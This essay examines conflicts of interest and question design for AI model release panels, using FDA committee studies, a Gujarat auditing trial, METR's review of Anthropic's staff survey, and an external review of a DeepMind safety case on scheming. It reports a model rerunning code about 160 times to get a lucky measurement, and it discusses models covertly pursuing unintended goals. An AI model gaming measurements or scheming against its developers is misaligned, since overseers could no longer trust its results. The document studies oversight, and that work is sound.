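The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on whether a drug is safe and effective enough to approve. The experts vote on specific questions, and the FDA has published their votes and some of their financial ties. Researchers can therefore check whether members with ties to the company that makes the drug vote for it more often.

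Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She estimated how different financial ties changed the odds of a vote in the sponsor's favour. The odds are the chance of a favourable vote divided by the chance of an unfavourable one, so a member who favours sponsors 60 per cent of the time has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.49 means that a member with a financial tie has 1.49 times the odds of a member without ties.

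The last column of the table converts her estimates into percentages, assuming that members without ties favour the sponsor 60 per cent of the time.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Favourable votes (per cent, illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 60 |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64 |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69 |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88 |

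The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if ties had no effect on votes. At the usual threshold of 0.05, Pham-Kanter found bias towards the sponsor among members with ties only to it, but not among those who also had ties to its competitors. She detected no bias among members with ties only to competitors.

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) reports a similar pattern for other kinds of tie. Members who owned a stake only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, were more likely to favour it than members without ties. Those who accepted honoraria (one-off fees) from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour it. Consulting was the most common conflict, at 34 per cent of those reported, followed by ownership (25 per cent) and paid speaking (19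 per cent). In the median meeting, about 13 per cent of members had a conflict.

The difference between exclusive and multiple ties is less certain than the p-values make it appear. Her figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.04 to 2.14 for members tied only to the sponsor, and about 0.77 to 1.75 for those with ties on both sides. The ranges overlap so much that the true effects could be the same. The estimate for advisory boards is even less precise, at about 1.6 to 15, so it supports a lean towards the sponsor but leaves its size very uncertain.

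Pham-Kanter offered two explanations for the contrast in an interview with Relias Media. People with several ties may depend less on any one company, or they may have differed from the start, perhaps by being more expert or more sceptical. If the second explanation is right, giving a biased member another client would not change how that member votes.

An employee who reviews their own company's model has an exclusive financial tie to that company. This tie is usually much stronger than that of a doctor who gives paid talks for a drug company, because the doctor would keep their main job if the company dropped them. Employees' bias toward their company could therefore be larger than the bias in Pham-Kanter's study, though we can't work out how much larger from her estimates.

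An outside evaluator with several AI companies as clients seems more like an FDA committee member with ties to several drug companies than one with ties to a single company. But a drug company can gain when the FDA rejects a competitor's drug, so ties to competing companies may give the member opposing incentives. AI companies may all prefer a lenient evaluator, and if so, having more clients would not cancel the bias.

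### What excluding reviewers costs

Drug companies often hire the doctors and researchers who know most about a treatment, so excluding everyone with financial ties may leave a committee short of expertise. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) describes a committee that had to discuss heart risks without a cardiologist, partly because of a conflict of interest. But it also reports that in votes on COX-2 painkillers, members with ties voted favourably 93 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for other members.

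In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara compared FDA committee members' votes, publications, research grants and links to industry, then used a statistical model to separately estimate each member's skill and the bias that came with financial ties. Members with ties were more likely to vote for a drug, but also more skilled. Kyle and Camara estimated that removing the ties would change the likelihood of a vote for approval only slightly.

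The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), which the lawyer James Cooper and the finance professor Joseph Golec worked on, makes a stronger case against excluding conflicted experts. It covers 5,719 votes on 416 drugs and biological products. Conflicted experts voted for approval 64.2 per cent of the time and other experts 62.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers recounted the votes without members who had ties to the sponsor, no recommendation changed. When they left out all conflicted members, five results changed, not all in the same direction.

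That result may be compatible with Pham-Kanter's. In the later years of the Searle data, 89.1 per cent of conflicts involved a competitor, so only about 11 per cent involved the sponsor alone. If members with exclusive ties favoured the sponsor 9 points more often and everyone else with a conflict voted like members without one, the overall gap would be about

0.11 × 9 ≈ 1 point

The actual gap was 1.6 points. A comparison that combines all conflicts could therefore miss a bias among the few members with exclusive ties. But the Searle researchers also found that members with ties to the sponsor voted for approval no more often than members with ties to competitors. That result is harder to reconcile with Pham-Kanter's findings.

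Recounting the votes also doesn't account for what conflicted members said in the meeting. If a member with shares in the sponsor persuaded two colleagues, removing that member's vote would leave the colleagues' votes unchanged. The Searle institute had a possible conflict of its own, because its oversight board included lawyers from the drug companies Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. The institute says that its work does not necessarily reflect the board's views and that independent reviewers checked the work.

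*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, conflicted members were less likely to vote for approval. The paper also reports that the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased after Congress tightened the rules in 2007 and the FDA effectively excluded members with conflicts.

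If members with financial ties had been helping weak drugs win approval, removing them should have lowered the number of votes for approval, but it did not. Their less expert replacements may have missed flaws that specialists would have noticed. In 2007, however, the FDA also changed how its committees voted, which complicates the comparison.

A systematic review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), also found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts affect their votes. The case for excluding anyone with any industry tie is therefore weak. Concern about people with a large stake only in the sponsor, as an AI company's employees have, is better supported.

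### Random assignment and central payment in Gujarat

In Gujarat, India, industrial plants have to commission pollution audits. They used to choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the next contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested another arrangement in a two-year randomised trial, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

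The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, as 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development projects, describes. The researchers kept the old system for some plants and gave the other 233 a new one, in which they

- assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit
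- sent an independent agency to repeat a random sample of the auditor's measurements
- paid auditors a bonus for accurate reports in the second year.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants. The plants then reduced their pollution. The researchers randomly chose which plants got the new system, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain these results.

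The trial tested the changes together, so comparing the two groups of plants does not show how much each change contributed. For instance, random assignment might have achieved little if nobody had checked the measurements. A company that copies only the cheapest part cannot expect the same improvement.

A regulator could copy the first two parts most directly. It could keep a list of qualified evaluators, pick one at random for each new model and pay them from a fund to which all AI developers contribute. The developer could not then reward a lenient evaluator with more work. But few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks, so developers could often guess which one would be picked, as with specialist seats on a panel.

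A company acting alone could fix the fee before testing starts and promise to pay it regardless of the findings. It could also commit to several reviews in advance, so that an evaluator would not lose the second by writing an unfavourable first report. The company would still be paying the evaluator, but it could let a body outside management choose which one to hire. According to the commentator Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report but had not used it.

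Repeating measurements would work as a check on some of the evidence that a release panel reads. A second team could rerun a random sample of tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and instructions, and compare the scores. The team could not check this way whether a model is "safe enough", because that is a judgment about acceptable risk and, unlike a chimney's emissions, can't be measured again.

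Paying reviewers a bonus for accuracy could do harm when nobody knows the right answer, because the company may end up rewarding them for agreeing with whoever checks their work. A bonus would make more sense for tests whose results a second team can reproduce.

### METR's terms for reviewing Anthropic's report

An external reviewer can depend on a company for information even if no money changes hands. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) illustrates such an arrangement. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

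METR's official review began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic shared non-public material with a small METR team. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements later that month, a draft review on 14 April and the finished text on 27 April. Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic examined the text before publication, mainly so that it could remove sensitive information. METR could tell readers about any removals, but Anthropic made none.

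But Anthropic also had a general veto over publication, which METR said was because the process was still being tried out. METR wants to move towards an arrangement in which the company can only redact sensitive details. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This made the veto less useful for hiding criticism, because outsiders could have asked what had happened to a review that never appeared.

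Anthropic allowed METR to publish substantial criticism. METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. METR's own conclusion relied in part on outside evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use.

A single published review cannot show how the veto affects reviewers in general. If Anthropic had blocked a harsher review of another model, readers might know only that METR had started one. Reviewers may also soften a draft to avoid a veto, and readers could not tell this from a lack of redactions.

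Drafts can also be changed for good reasons. In a post of 8 May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated version that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The updated version dropped one significant issue and one minor one. Because METR published both versions and explained the differences, readers can judge whether the changes were justified. They can't do this when a company negotiates over a single confidential draft.

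METR had narrower terms in a separate assessment of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A summary by METR (2026) says the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its public report. They therefore couldn't block an unwelcome conclusion, but they could still withhold from the public the evidence that best supported it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses this by stating that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

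The terms that Apollo Research later agreed with OpenAI have a similar purpose. They bar OpenAI from removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. None of these terms guarantees that a company will invite the same reviewer back, so an evaluator that needs access to future models may still hesitate to publish a damaging report, even with full control of the text.

### Recusal and waiting periods

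Recusal means a reviewer with a conflict of interest steps aside from the decision. US government rules bar FDA committee members from meetings that could affect their own financial interests, and the FDA has members declare those interests on a form to check this. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), called for the FDA to be more open about how it decides who has a conflict.

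A strict ban on reviewers with a financial interest would disqualify every member of most internal release panels, since all employees have a financial interest in their employer. A company could instead bar the people with the most to gain from a particular release, such as the head of the product team or anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date. The remaining members would still have an interest in the company's success, so the panel would also need some voting members from outside the company.

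Employees could still answer factual questions from the panel's voting members, then leave before the panel discusses its decision. This would limit the employees' influence, but the panel might miss an error that an employee would have corrected, so it would need a way to call them back.

Declaration forms can also miss indirect ties. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members who represent patients or consumers, even though some are active in groups that receive money from drug companies. In the Searle data, patient representatives with declared conflicts voted for approval 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent for those without, though this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08). An AI panel's form should ask whether the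 reviewer, or the reviewer's university or charity, takes money from the developer.

A waiting period deals with ties that ended recently. A panel could refuse anyone who had received funding from an AI company in the previous 24 months. That would exclude a researcher whose grant ended last year, but admit one whose grant ended 25 months ago and who hopes for another. Two years is an arbitrary limit, and nobody has tested what length would best reduce bias on release panels. A longer period would exclude more people with lingering loyalties, but also more people with recent experience of advanced models.

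Waiting periods before service cannot prevent a reviewer from wanting a job at the company afterwards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on AI law, disclosed that one of its writers had since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. This does not suggest that either was biased, but to rule out that possibility, a release panel would also have to restrict members' employment after they left, and many qualified people would probably decline to serve.

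### Confidential panels and state rules

People without ties to a company may also lack access to its evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. If publishing test materials would be dangerous, the conference would have a confidential panel or approved independent auditors examine them. The public would receive a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers had examined.

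If a company could not share the materials even with that panel, it could still mention its claim in the paper, but could not use it as scientific support for saying that a model was below a danger threshold or safe to release. This gives the company a reason to grant access. However, the proposal covers only research papers, so a company could avoid the panel by announcing its conclusions in a blog post. The proposal also does not give the panel power over releases.

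State laws can apply to companies that would not volunteer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and it gives government bodies a role in checking developers' claims. Singer and colleagues say the act has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and argue that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI.

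Gujarat's experience suggests that more auditing will not be enough if developers can choose and pay their own auditors. Plants there already had to obtain audits, and many of the reports were false. State rules on AI auditors would therefore need to cover who selects the auditor, who pays and who can stop publication. A ban on auditors owning shares in the developer would be easier to enforce, but it would not stop an auditor from being lenient to win the next contract.

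### Disclosure

Disclosing an interest is easier than removing it and lets the panel keep its experts. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) provides a detailed example. Three of its researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests to AI developers, and two of them own equity in it. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market and that Irregular's researchers helped design the study.

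RAND, the research institute that ran the work with Irregular, then gave this statement to independent reviewers with no financial stake in the recommendations. It asked them to check whether the study's design favoured the authors who had conflicts of interest and whether the evidence justified the recommendations. A release panel could do the same when it receives tests from an evaluator with a commercial interest. Its reviewers could then use the disclosure to check specific parts of the evidence, rather than just trusting the evaluator a little less.

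Experiments give reason to doubt that disclosure alone is enough. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteers guessed too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

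Disclosure can also have no measurable effect. In a randomised trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues gave some peer reviewers the authors' conflict of interest statements and withheld them from others. The two groups rated the papers similarly. RAND's more specific questions might work better, but the trial suggests that adding a declaration to a release file may change nothing.

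Disclosure has a further weakness on an internal panel. If every member owns shares in the company, each already knows that the others do, and the chief executive who receives their advice probably has a larger stake. It would be more informative to disclose differences between members, such as the size of each holding, planned sales and any bonus that depends on the release.

Public disclosure could also encourage people to disguise their ties. Pham-Kanter warned that a doctor with ties to only one company might seek money from others to look like the experts with several ties, who appeared unbiased. She recommended looking at the nature of each tie, especially ownership and advisory board membership, instead of counting ties. Her study was possible because the FDA had disclosed members' votes as well as their financial interests. If AI companies published only reviewers' financial interests,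 readers would know who might be biased but could not check whether those reviewers voted differently.

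## Writing the question that reviewers answer

Reviewers with no financial stake in a release can still lean towards one answer because of how the company asks the question. The best documented AI case is a staff survey that Anthropic ran in early 2026 on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The staff provided evidence to the two officers who made the decision rather than acting as a release panel, but a panel's ballot can have the same faults as their questionnaire.

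### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes the model's safety tests, including an assessment of whether it had reached a capability threshold called AI R&D-4. A model reaches this threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods of assessing risk would stop working.

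A model that failed Anthropic's automated research tasks was clearly below the threshold, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them, so the tasks could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. On one task it made a program run 427 times faster, and Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

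The main question was whether better tools and scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and lets it act) would probably turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this unlikely and three thought it likely. Two thought the model could already do the job.

Several of the five who gave the higher-risk answers seemed to contradict themselves elsewhere in the survey. Some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It summarised the result as 0 of 16.

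That count was wrong by one. When METR reviewed Anthropic's later Risk Report, which used the same survey, it objected that the company had counted one of the five as answering no, although that person had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up and one did not directly answer. This was the significant issue that METR dropped from its updated review.

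METR also noticed that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, while the Risk Report left out the word "modest". Without that word, readers would think the staff had ruled out more than they had. The difference could matter a great deal, because Opus 4.6 achieved its 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, and only 190-fold with the standard one. According to Anthropic, some respondents thought the model would already qualify if it had powerful enough scaffolding and tools.

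### Objections to the questionnaire

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would have ticked that box if they had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, or at 1 per cent. METR rated this as a significant issue, meaning that it made the claim meaningfully less certain without overturning the report's main conclusion.

Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing level of safeguards, but that asking whether the model was at least 50 per cent likely to have reached a threshold was the wrong question. He argued that a company has to rule out that its model has reached the threshold, and should treat even a 10 per cent chance as if it had.

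Whether 10 per cent is the right line depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, M the cost of missing this and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as if it had crossed is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, it is 1 per cent. The survey could not show whether the staff's estimates were above or below either of the two lower thresholds.

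If Opus 4.6 did cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, missing it may have done less harm than Zvi's argument implies. Anthropic described the model as in a "gray zone" and took the two precautions that crossing the threshold would have required. It already had the necessary security in place, and on 10 February, shortly after the release, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

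METR also doubted that staff can judge such questions accurately, particularly how much a model they have hardly used could improve with better scaffolding. Its doubts come from its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. The 16 Anthropic staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by anything from 30 to 700 per cent. Some of that range may reflect real differences between their jobs, but nobody measured how much.

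The survey's wording could also have biased answers downward. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for its next level of safeguards), and it opened with an explanation that the answers would help rule that level in or out. The label above the most important question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but suspected that the framing made staff somewhat more likely to understate the model's abilities. It rated this a minor issue, along with the small sample and the selective follow-up.

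The question may also have been about the wrong thing, because a model could speed up AI development dramatically without completely replacing any researcher. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction of research. A respondent could truthfully rule out a drop-in replacement and still expect this kind of speed-up.

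Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low, because it had evidence from outside the report. Anthropic privately provided some of this evidence, including details of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the evidence in the original Risk Report alone.

### Asking only some people again

Following up with only one side can change a survey's result even when the second round adds no information. Suppose one in five people switch their answer whenever someone asks them again, whatever the truth. The survey starts with 5 people who say yes (the model could replace a researcher) and 11 who say no.

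- If Anthropic asks only the 5 again, 1 of them switches on average, which leaves 4.
- If it asks all 16 again, 1 person switches from yes to no and 2.2 switch from no to yes, which makes 6.2.

Neither figure is closer to the truth, because the switching is random. But with selective follow-up, errors can only lower the count, while with equal follow-up, errors can raise or lower it.

Random switching probably does not explain the result at Anthropic. If each reviewer had a one-in-five chance of switching, the chance that at least four of the five would switch is about 0.7 per cent. More likely, something about the follow-up made them switch. They may have misread the question, which is plausible given the contradictions in their earlier answers.

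Pressure is another possible cause. METR pointed out that employees may find it harder to give a high-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. Zvi wondered whether the follow-up had reminded people how important it was not to say yes, though he offered no evidence from the conversations. METR had no reason to expect that these follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them.

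Even if Anthropic's account of the five is correct, the final count may be too low. Misreadings in one direction suggest that the question was unclear, so some of the other eleven may have misread it in the opposite direction. One might have pictured a more senior researcher, and another might have assumed the model would keep its present tools. If two of the eleven had made such mistakes, a follow-up with everyone would have ended at 2 of 16.

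### What 16 answers can show

Taken at face value, the result of 0 of 16 gives a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of about 17 per cent on the share of all such staff who would say yes. If that share is s, the chance that 16 people picked at random would all say no is (1 − s)¹⁶, which is 5 per cent when s is about 17 per cent and lower when s is larger.

The bound depends heavily on how Anthropic counted.

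| Count | Upper bound on the share who would say yes (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 16, as Anthropic summarised it | 17 |
| 0 of 15, leaving out the person who did not answer | 18 |
| 5 of 16, using the first answers | 55 |

Anthropic would have needed 59 people, all saying no, to bring the bound down to 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes a random sample, but Anthropic chose the participants deliberately. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models. This time, Anthropic included people from general research channels and infrastructure jobs, because heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. METR recommended that future surveys state what access each participant had and for how long.

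The 17 per cent describes what staff would say, not the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Staff could all be wrong for the same reason. For example, they might all have answered without trying the model with the experimental scaffold that more than doubled its performance on one task.

An invented case shows how much this matters. Suppose that before the survey an officer puts the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at 30 per cent. She also thinks that if it has crossed, there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole staff will miss this for a shared reason, and that otherwise at least one person will say yes. If it has not crossed, everyone says no. After a unanimous no, the probability that it has crossed is

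(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4 per cent

A survey of 1,600 people would give her the same 4 per cent, because a larger sample does not correct an error that everyone shares. She could reduce that error by having the staff try the model with the best scaffold before they answer.

### How Anthropic's later evidence changed

Anthropic ran a similar survey of 18 people for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave the model a 50 per cent chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall "with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not hold one this time.

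By July, Anthropic had stopped reporting such a survey in its case on AI research. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its conclusion on daily use of the model and on measures of how fast the company's research is progressing.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 | None reported |
| Thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 | – |
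| Thought it could within three months | 3 (over 50 per cent chance) | 4 (50 per cent chance) | – |
| Follow-up | Only the 5 above | None | – |
| Higher-risk answers in Anthropic's summary | 0 | 5 | – |
| Main basis for the decision | Staff survey | Daily use | Daily use and measures of research speed |

Most of the apparent rise from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18 in the summaries comes from dropping the follow-up. The first answers barely changed, from 31 per cent to 28 per cent (assuming that the one and the four in the second survey were different people). The expected fall after a "clarifying dialogue" is also weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because the earlier dialogue included only people whose answers could move down.

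Anthropic called the second survey "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. Zvi objected that the results also seemed consistent with the opposite conclusion. A survey result supports a conclusion only if that result would be less likely if the conclusion were false, and Anthropic had not worked out what answers a real drop-in replacement would receive.

By then, the company had also changed the threshold. Under the newer policy, a model crosses it if it could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. The survey still asked about entry-level staff. A reliable no would help rule out a model replacing the whole research staff, but a yes would not show that it could replace senior people. Neither answer would settle whether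 AI was speeding up progress in some other way.

The main evidence on Mythos Preview was the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic considered this judgment well informed but admitted that its basis was hard to explain to outsiders. The company also published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model reran the same code about 160 times, mostly to get a lucky measurement. Staff found these examples by searching reports of problems, so the examples show that the model makes strange mistakes but not how often it makes them compared with an entry-level researcher.

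For Opus 5, Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress, but for competitive reasons it published only some of the measures behind this finding. Months of daily use by a whole company may well be better evidence than 18 questionnaires, but it is harder to check. METR could find the miscounted answer in the questionnaires because Anthropic had counted the answers.

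### Writing the ballot

A ballot for a release panel should first define the ability that reviewers are judging. Anthropic found out only afterwards that some staff had been thinking of a different threshold. Before the vote, an organiser could show reviewers two or three short descriptions of imaginary models and ask which meet the definition. If the reviewers disagree, the definition needs more work. It should name the tools the model has, instead of calling them "modest", and specify whether success in one field of research is enough. Anthropic expected a model over its threshold to receive many yes answers across most or all of its internal fields, but left open how many.

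The wording should not reveal which answer the company expects. METR recommended cutting the phrase about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" and no longer describing the survey as a way to rule something out. An organiser probably can't measure the effect of such phrases on her own panel, because she would need about 90 people for each version of the question to have a good chance of detecting a shift from 30 to 50 per cent of yes answers. She can still use the neutral wording, which takes no extra effort.

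Reviewers should give probabilities as numbers, which distinguish a reviewer who thinks an outcome is 40 per cent likely from one who thinks it is 1 per cent likely. Anthropic's answer options did not make this distinction. METR suggested either adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. Numbers do not make a reviewer's judgment more accurate, and a figure of 3 per cent may look more exact than the thinking behind it.

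For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the ballot could contain two questions:

1. What is the probability that this model, without safeguards and with the tools listed in the file, would give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon?
2. If it would, what is the probability that someone gets past the planned safeguards and causes severe harm within a year of release?

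A reviewer who answers 30 per cent and 2 per cent puts the chance of severe harm by this route at 0.6 per cent. The company can compare that figure with the risk it has decided to accept, so reviewers do not have to mix their own risk tolerance into the estimate.

Asking about capability and safeguards separately can also expose a conflict that a single vote would hide. Suppose a company releases a model if it is below the capability threshold, or if it is above the threshold but its safeguards are sufficient. Five reviewers answer as follows.

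| Reviewer | Is the model above the threshold? | Are the safeguards sufficient for a model above it? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Yes |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | No |
| E | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 3 to 2 | No, 4 to 1 | Yes, 3 to 2 |

The panel votes for release, although most of its members think the model is above the threshold and most think the safeguards are too weak for such a model. No reviewer has been inconsistent. The company has to decide before the vote whether the separate answers or the final recommendations will count, since otherwise it can pick whichever gives the result it wants.

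The same goes for the level at which the answers trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic had not set in advance how many yes answers would trigger them for Opus 4.6, and Zvi asked how many would have changed the company's decision. Readers could have taken five yes answers out of 16 as either a warning or a comfortable majority for no. A company could instead commit to treating the model as above the threshold if the panel's median estimate exceeds 10 per cent.

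Sometimes there are good reasons to change a limit. In a trial of whether Opus 4.6 could help experts plan the reconstruction of a virus, Anthropic had planned to treat fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important sign of rising ability. After more analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the limit to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. The people using the model averaged 6.6 errors, which was above both limits, so the change didn't affect the outcome. If the result had been closer, readers would need to know whether the company had changed the limit before or after seeing it, so the record should give the date and reason for any change.

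The organiser should treat all reviewers alike when answers need clarification. She can send everyone the same written explanation, ask everyone to answer again before they hear one another's views, and keep both sets of answers. If there isn't time, she can follow up with a few reviewers chosen at random from the whole panel. Some answers will contradict each other, as several did at Anthropic, and she can query those too, provided she checks the low-risk answers for contradictions as carefully as the high-risk ones. If a reviewer still hasn't answered the question, the organiser should list that answer as missing in the result.

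## Assessing the evidence independently before discussion

When reviewers discuss the evidence before voting, one person's mistake can spread to the whole panel. If a respected engineer remarks that the tests look convincing, colleagues may read the evidence less critically, and the panel could end up with six approvals that rest on one person's reading. An organiser can guard against this by collecting an independent initial assessment from each reviewer, a written judgment made before hearing the others' views.

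### How many opinions six reviewers amount to

The benefit of asking several people depends on how similar their mistakes are. Suppose that n reviewers estimate the same probability, and that each reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the estimates has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of σ²/n. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the variance rises to

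(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A smaller panel with unrelated errors would have the same variance. Its size is the effective number of reviewers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With six reviewers and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between their errors, the effective number of independent reviewers is 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7. The average of all six judgments is therefore slightly less reliable than the average from two reviewers whose errors are unrelated.

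| Error correlation ρ | Effective number, 6 reviewers | Effective number, 12 reviewers | Upper limit for any panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | None |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between panelists' judgments (ρ) is 0.5, doubling a panel from six people to twelve barely changes the effective number of independent judgments. Reducing ρ to 0.3 raises that number from 1.7 to 2.4 with the original six people. These values are only illustrations, because nobody appears to have measured ρ for a release panel.

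When reviewers talk before assessing the evidence, the correlation between their judgments (ρ) tends to rise. Private assessment prevents that rise but can't remove the correlation that comes from reading the same file, having similar training or working for the same company.

Even with a low ρ, averaging can't remove a shared bias like Panel A's in the earlier example. Suppose every reviewer tends to estimate 10 points too low, and the estimates scatter around that level with a standard deviation of 12 points. The typical error, which is the square root of bias² + noise², is

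- 15.6 points for one reviewer
- 13.6 points for the average of six reviewers with ρ = 0.5
- 11.1 points for the average of six reviewers whose scatter is unrelated
- 10 points for the average of an unlimited number of such reviewers.

Discussion can make a shared bias harder to notice. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, point out that people who learn one another's estimates usually move towards the more common ones. If the group was biased to begin with, its estimates then cluster more tightly around the wrong answer, and the members seem to agree.

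### Six outside reviewers of a DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) shows how a team can combine private and group work on a real AI safety case. The team examined an argument that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro and scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

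The team had six members, who each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They

1. studied safety cases and Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining them
2. read DeepMind's paper alone, and each wrote down their doubts and whether they thought the argument was complete
3. checked the argument's scope and logic, with two members taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work
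4. drew up a model of the system whose safety DeepMind was claiming
5. brainstormed together about how the AI could cause severe harm, and worked out four of the routes in detail
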